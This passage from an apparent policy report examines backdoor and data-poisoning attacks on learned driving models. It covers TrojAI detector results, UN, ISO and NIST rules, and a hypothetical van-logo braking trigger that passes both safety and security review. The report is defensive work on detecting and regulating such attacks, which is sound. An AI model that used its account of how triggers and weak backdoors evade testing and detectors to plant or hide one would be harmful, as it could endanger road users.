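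TrojAI eventually scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. This suits a comparison between detectors because it doesn't depend on where each team sets its threshold for an alarm. A carmaker has to choose a threshold, though, and the meaning of an alarm then depends on how common backdoors are:

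$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

Here $d$ is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, $a$ is the share of clean models that it flags, and $b$ is the share of all models that have a backdoor. With $d = 90\%$ and $a = 5\%$, about 95% of alarms are correct if half the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI. If only one model in 1,000 is backdoored, that falls to less than 2%. An alarm would then be a reason to investigate the model, but not enough evidence to accuse its supplier.

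False alarms were a persistent problem. Reese and colleagues report that clean models can learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as linking cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted triggers. A driving policy could learn from untampered recordings to brake beside a certain kind of van. The developer would have to fix this fault even if nobody planted it, so the distinction hardly matters for road safety, but it is very important when investigating who caused the fault.

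Detectors also depended on conditions that a real assessor may not have. They often overfitted to the models the teams had received, and changes in training settings or the trigger could disrupt them. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the parameters became less effective as models grew. The largest models in the programme had about 9 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Alpamayo 2 Super. Detection was much easier when the backdoored model was a fine-tuned version of a known clean one, because the detector could examine just the changes. A carmaker that receives a fine-tuned copy of a public model could make the same comparison if it trusts the original.

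Another difficulty is that backdoors can be harder to detect when they work only some of the time. In one set of question-answering language models, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to detect as strong ones. In another set, four detectors had separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors their performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. An exercise for driving should therefore include backdoors that activate in, say, 30% of encounters, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a more reliable one.

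Wong and colleagues propose a public competition in CARLA in which some teams develop adversarial attacks and others develop more robust driving agents. A similar competition for backdoors would need hidden sets of clean and poisoned policies, with triggers ranging from printed symbols to coordinated traffic. The organisers could repeat it with different levels of access, from running the model in a simulator to inspecting its parameters and training data. Comparing the results would show how much each kind of access helps an assessor.

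Such an exercise would measure the share of backdoors found, the share of clean models wrongly flagged and the simulation time spent. It should also record whether the second team recovered the trigger and the target action. TrojAI excluded human inspection because its goal was to develop automated detectors, but a driving exercise should allow it because an engineer might notice that a car always brakes in the same odd situation even if no detector flags the model.

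The number of models also limits what this exercise can show. If the second team finds all 20 planted backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. That bound applies only to backdoors like those 20, and a real attacker who has read the published results can choose a different kind.

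## What standards and regulators require, and what evidence is missing before deployment

A manufacturer can probably put a driverless car on the road in any major market without having to show that nobody tampered with its training data. Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many also ask for protection against hacking. Poisoned data can go unchecked under both requirements, because safety engineers look mainly for accidental failures and security engineers mainly protect software and networks.

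### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but it also has members outside Europe. The US, China and Japan voted in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

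The forum adopted two legal instruments that share the same technical basis but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose whether to write into national law.

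Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, it will be considered adopted and take effect after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a wait of about one month, but the treaty notice is the better authority.

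The rules apply from Level 3 upwards, where the car does all the driving in certain conditions. They exclude many of the learned driving models that customers use today, such as OpenPilot and the supervised version of Tesla's FSD, because these need constant supervision.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes manufacturers' duties under the draft that went to the vote. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures covering the vehicle's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. The safety case is the argument, based on this evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

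After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must also have a recorder that stores data about the driving system in a standard format and protects the data from manipulation.

The draft's general standard is that the car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It sets no numerical performance limits, but some requirements are absolute, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A regulator could cite that requirement after a backdoor caused a crash, but it would not help anyone find the backdoor beforehand.

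The draft regulation does address deliberate attacks, under cybersecurity. Inside Global Tech lists cybersecurity and software updates among the technical requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, by a company that sells vehicle security, describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, in line with the existing UN Regulations 155 and 156. Neither account mentions training data or poisoning, nor does Sidley's. These summaries may omit a clause, but the draft probably doesn't include a duty to prove that training data is clean. Such a duty would be a major new burden, and the industry's detailed objections to the draft don't mention one either. The draft does address artificial intelligence in some form, because two trade bodies, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a paper, *ADS* (2025), to clarify its statement on the subject.

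The drafters could still address poisoning explicitly in the guidance document they are writing or in future amendments. The guidance covers how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for a meeting in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters also plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

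### Poisoned data in the existing standards

Six other documents cover parts of the problem. Only UN Regulation 155 has legal force of its own.

| Document | Edition | Legal force | Poisoned data and adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In force since 2021, with later amendments | Binding in the EU and other places that apply it | Lists threats to servers, communications, updates and vehicle code, but does not name training data |
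| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | 2021 | Voluntary; manufacturers often use it to help meet Regulation 155 | Gives a general method for finding threats, which a company can choose to apply to training data |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | Voluntary | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence | 2024 | Voluntary | Covers the quality and life cycle of datasets, mainly to prevent accidental errors |
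| UL 4600, safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Voluntary | Covers machine learning and its data; expects a security plan but leaves most of the detail to other standards |
| NIST AI 100-2, taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | 2025 | Voluntary reference | Defines poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks and discusses defences, but sets no requirements for vehicles |

Regulation 155 could cover poisoning without any change to its wording. The text on EUR-Lex defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an asset, or in a protective measure, that a threat can exploit. If a manufacturer counts its training recordings as an asset, a dishonest data supplier is a threat to them. Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers,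 so an approval authority could ask about poisoned data today. But nothing in the annex of example threats would prompt either side to raise the issue, and a manufacturer may read the regulation as applying only to the finished vehicle and the servers it connects to.

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the same choice to the company. The company first lists its assets, then works out how someone could damage each one and rates how serious and feasible each attack would be. An analysis that lists the steering computer and the update server but omits the folder of labelled clips can follow this method fully and still miss the attacks described in earlier sections.

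ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still cause harm, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, then test to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, although a planted trigger seems to fit that group. Testing for unknown hazards under the standard also relies largely on varied driving, which rarely produces a trigger that an attacker chose because it is rare.

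The two documents most useful for learned models are the least binding. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers a framework for specifying, collecting and checking datasets, and a team that follows it closely might notice some crude poisoning. The NIST taxonomy names the attacks directly. It calls adversarial inputs "evasion" attacks and separates poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that plants a backdoor. Vehicle regulators could refer to it for terminology.

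### The position in the EU, US, UK and China

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they include a section on cyber security and software updates (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022). In March 2026 the Commission lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN regulation into its approval system soon after adoption.

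The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. Driving regulations lack such a requirement, and the Act largely exempts vehicles that come under EU type-approval law. For these vehicles, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules, so the requirements do not bind carmakers directly.

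In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks and enforces afterwards. Sidley says the UN text does not change US law, and considers it almost certain that the US will not copy it into regulations. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. US law requires such standards to be objective and testable. A braking distance meets that requirement much more easily than a claim about a dataset's history, so a rule on poisoning would probably have to take another form.

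Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme, in June. Participating companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes. NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 guidance on automated driving one chapter at a time, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. A chapter on training data would be quicker to produce than a regulation, but companies could ignore it.

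Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up three stages: technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation to drive itself, and regulation while in use, with an independent body to investigate incidents. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes the safety principles that ministers will apply at the authorisation stage. Like the UN, the department sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the principles to cover the supply chain and third-party providers too. The department replied that other parts of the framework could deal better with many of these issues, and it is handling cyber security separately. The department may be right, but nobody has yet said which part of the framework will cover a company that supplies recordings.

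China's mandatory cybersecurity standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. China is also preparing a mandatory standard for automated driving systems. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The report does not list the additions. If China includes checks on training data, other regulators could copy its rule, since manufacturers that sell there would have to produce the evidence anyway.

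### How a poisoned model passes both reviews

In a hypothetical case, a supplier of recordings plants the backdoor discussed earlier, in which a logo on the back of a van makes the car brake hard. The manufacturer then follows every rule described above.

The safety team begins with the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. It derives test scenarios from this description, many with vans ahead, and runs them in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The model passes because it follows thousands of vans correctly and brakes when they brake, and none of them carries the logo that triggers the backdoor.

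More tests of the same kind would not change this. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, complains that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations but have no guidance on how many scenarios are enough. The complaint is fair, and backdoors make the problem harder. If the trigger is a particular logo on a van, anyone who doesn't know about it will see an ordinary van, so no analysis of road conditions would identify that van as a case to test.

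The security team restricts access to the training servers, encrypts the car's connections and digitally signs the finished model so that the car will refuse any other file. Outside specialists try to break into the car and fail. These protections work as intended, but a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the manufacturer released. That file already contains the backdoor, and every car in the fleet accepts it because the signature is valid. The signature also prevents anyone else from altering the file.

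An auditor then examines the company's procedures and finds that both teams followed them. But the safety team assumes the recordings are genuine because security is another team's responsibility, and the security team assumes that a model that passed its safety tests is fit to sign.

The usual way of estimating risk hides the problem too. For a fault that appears only in a certain situation, the expected number of crashes per kilometre is

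$$R = \lambda \times P(\text{fault}\mid\text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{fault})$$

where $\lambda$ is how often the situation arises per kilometre. Suppose the logo appears by chance once in 10 million kilometres, the backdoor then activates 90% of the time, and half of the activations cause a crash. The result is one crash in about 22 million kilometres. An engineer who somehow knew about the fault, but thought it accidental, might rank it below many others.

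If there is an attacker, ordinary traffic no longer determines the frequency $\lambda$, because anyone with the logo and a van can create the situation at will. Each attempt has a 45% chance of causing a crash. If the situation is rare in normal traffic, an accidental fault is less dangerous, but a planted one is easier to hide. A safety case that relies on the situation being rare must separately show that nobody can gain from creating it.

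A safety case is still a good place to close the gap, because it sets out claims and the evidence for them. If the manufacturer added the claim that nobody has planted a harmful behaviour in the model, assessors would see how little evidence supports it.

### Evidence for a pre-deployment review

Six kinds of evidence would support that claim. Existing rules already require parts of some of them.

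| Evidence | Existing rules | Proposal or precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where training data came from and who changed it | The UN rules cover safety requirements in the supply chain, apparently without naming training data | Burbano and colleagues recommend audits of data sources | Contracts and suppliers' cooperation |
| Control over who can change labels and weights | Regulation 155 covers software in the vehicle; none of these rules names labels | NVIDIA had second annotators and auditors check labels for Alpamayo-R1 | Reviewers' time |
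| Exercises with planted backdoors | None | IARPA's TrojAI programme; Wong and colleagues propose a contest for adversarial attacks | Training many extra models |
| A safeguard with its own sensor data | The UN rules require a safe fallback, but no particular technology | Tests of OpenPilot by Chen, Xiao and colleagues | Hardware in every car |
| Retesting after updates | UN Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage updates | NHTSA's adjustable terms for exempted vehicles | Slower releases |
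| Incident reports | Mandatory for certain crashes in the US, and part of the UN rules | NHTSA plans to make its reporting order a permanent regulation | Investigation, data storage and privacy |

#### Data records and access

Creating data records takes little computing. If each of the 115,000 hours of video behind Alpamayo 2 Super takes up 30 gigabytes, the total is about 3.5 million gigabytes. Fifty processors could fingerprint all of it in less than a day at one gigabyte per second each.

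Getting the records from suppliers would be much harder. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that manufacturers have limited knowledge of their suppliers' own suppliers, some of which are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. It adds that contracts and trade secrets may restrict what manufacturers can document. MEMA (2026), the trade association for US vehicle suppliers, objects to rules that would make individual suppliers prove the safety of the whole driving system, because suppliers do not control the system's design or where it operates.

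Each objection is reasonable alone, but together they would make the manufacturer, rather than the supplier, responsible for data that only the supplier could trace. Requiring data suppliers only to certify where each recording came from and list every edit would avoid most of MEMA's objection, because they would not have to promise anything about how the finished car drives.

Control over labels and weights depends on simple measures, such as logging every change and barring people from approving their own. These measures take little effort for weights, since few people need to alter them. Labels are harder to protect because thousands of people may edit them. A manufacturer could concentrate on changes to recorded actions, rewards and the rules that compute rewards, because these edits have the most influence over the vehicle's path.

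#### Planted-backdoor exercises

Testing whether reviewers can find deliberately planted backdoors would be the most direct evidence that a company's checks work, but no regulator asks for such a test. The effort required grows quickly with the level of confidence needed. By the calculation in the previous section, reviewers would have to find all 59 backdoors planted in a test to conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%.

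Few companies could train a full-sized policy that many times. Others could fine-tune copies of one model or use smaller models, but either shortcut makes the exercise less realistic.

Someone independent should choose the triggers, and the UN rules already require an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the draft does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the company, partly to protect confidential information. Internal reviewers would work for a planted-backdoor exercise if the team that plants the triggers does not report to the team that has to find them.

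The Alliance also warns that a detailed safety case could become evidence against the manufacturer that wrote it, because opponents in US lawsuits can demand a company's internal documents. The same could happen to the results of a backdoor exercise in which a company fails to detect a third of the tampered models. Such results may need some legal protection, because companies otherwise have a reason not to run the exercise.

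#### Independent safeguards and retesting

An independent safeguard adds to the cost of every car, unlike a one-off review. The OpenPilot tests described earlier suggest that the safeguard can be worth its cost, at least against false distance readings. Sidley notes that the UN rules do not mandate any particular technology, so an approval authority can't demand a radar. But it can ask the manufacturer to show in the safety case what happens when the main model's output is wrong even though the sensors are working, which would be hard for a manufacturer with no independent check.

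Retesting matters because retraining changes a model's parameters $\theta$, and evidence about the old parameters may not apply to the new ones. Retraining on a single batch of new recordings can also introduce a backdoor into a clean model. MEMA argues that safety improvements should reach cars quickly over the air, without unnecessary regulatory hurdles, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that heavy documentation will slow development. Both concerns are reasonable, because delaying an update that fixes a real fault also reduces safety.

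A compromise would be to tie the depth of retesting to what has changed. A company could automatically run a fixed set of trigger and near-trigger tests before every release, and repeat the full exercise only when it adds a new data supplier, adopts a new pretrained model or changes how it computes rewards. NHTSA could already accommodate this for vehicles exempt from some federal standards, such as those without a steering wheel. It now issues them operating permissions that it can revise as a driving system develops, because it found that a single fixed set of conditions rarely suits such systems.

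#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the most developed of the six. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain US crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. From June through December 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 driver assistance, a combined rate of roughly 200 a month. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

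The reports are much less likely to reveal a backdoor. They cover crashes, whereas the early signs would often be harmless, such as hard braking for no visible reason on an empty road. Investigators would also need to compare events across the fleet to notice that an unusual van was present each time. They could do this only if each car had stored the camera images and the positions of nearby vehicles from before the event, along with the model version in use. Regulators could require reports of unexplained hard braking and swerving, but there would be many of them, and recordings of the street raise privacy concerns.

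The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN draft's reporting thresholds are too broad. For example, it says that going to a pharmacy for a bandage might count as medical attention. A more practical rule might require manufacturers to search their own records for unexplained manoeuvres and report only groups of them that have something in common.

#### Who would read the evidence

All six depend on assessors who can judge what they receive. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft proposes. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review because it represents the companies that would have to submit the safety cases. But MEMA also finds that the draft lacks clear common criteria for when a simulation result is good enough. Most published evidence about backdoors comes from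 simulators, and an authority that can't yet decide how far to trust a simulated motorway merge will find a simulated attack even harder to judge.

### Would the effort be better spent on ordinary failures?

Driverless cars regularly fail without being attacked. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It treated this as a basic deficiency rather than a collection of rare cases. By contrast, no backdoor attack on a production vehicle is publicly known, and work on backdoors takes engineers' time away from fixing the failures NHTSA has documented.

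The Department for Transport rejects a stricter safety standard partly because slower deployment would postpone safety benefits. It cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, while noting that the result applies to one operator in the US. The same argument applies to a demanding new review for backdoors.

This objection is right about priorities for a company whose cars still drive into emergency scenes. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing about backdoors, because the two kinds of failure are discovered in different ways. Ordinary failures show up in incident reports, and a regulator that sees a pattern can demand a correction, as NHTSA did. A well-hidden backdoor produces no pattern until someone uses it, and it may then affect every car with the same model on the same day. Nobody has a sound estimate of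 how likely such an attack is, so comparing expected harm can't settle the question.

Much of the work also protects against ordinary faults as well as attacks. A separate braking system helps whether the model misses a fire engine because of flashing lights or because of poisoned training data. Data records help engineers find the mislabelled clips behind an ordinary fault. Retesting catches both accidental and deliberate damage from an update. Only the planted-backdoor exercises and the specialised detectors are mainly about attackers, and these are the ones a regulator could reasonably postpone or limit to the largest fleets.

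Data records are the worst item to postpone, because a manufacturer can't later fingerprint recordings as they were on the day they arrived. It can still add a radar to next year's model or run a backdoor exercise after a warning. But if it later suspects an attack, it will need records that it began keeping when it collected the data.
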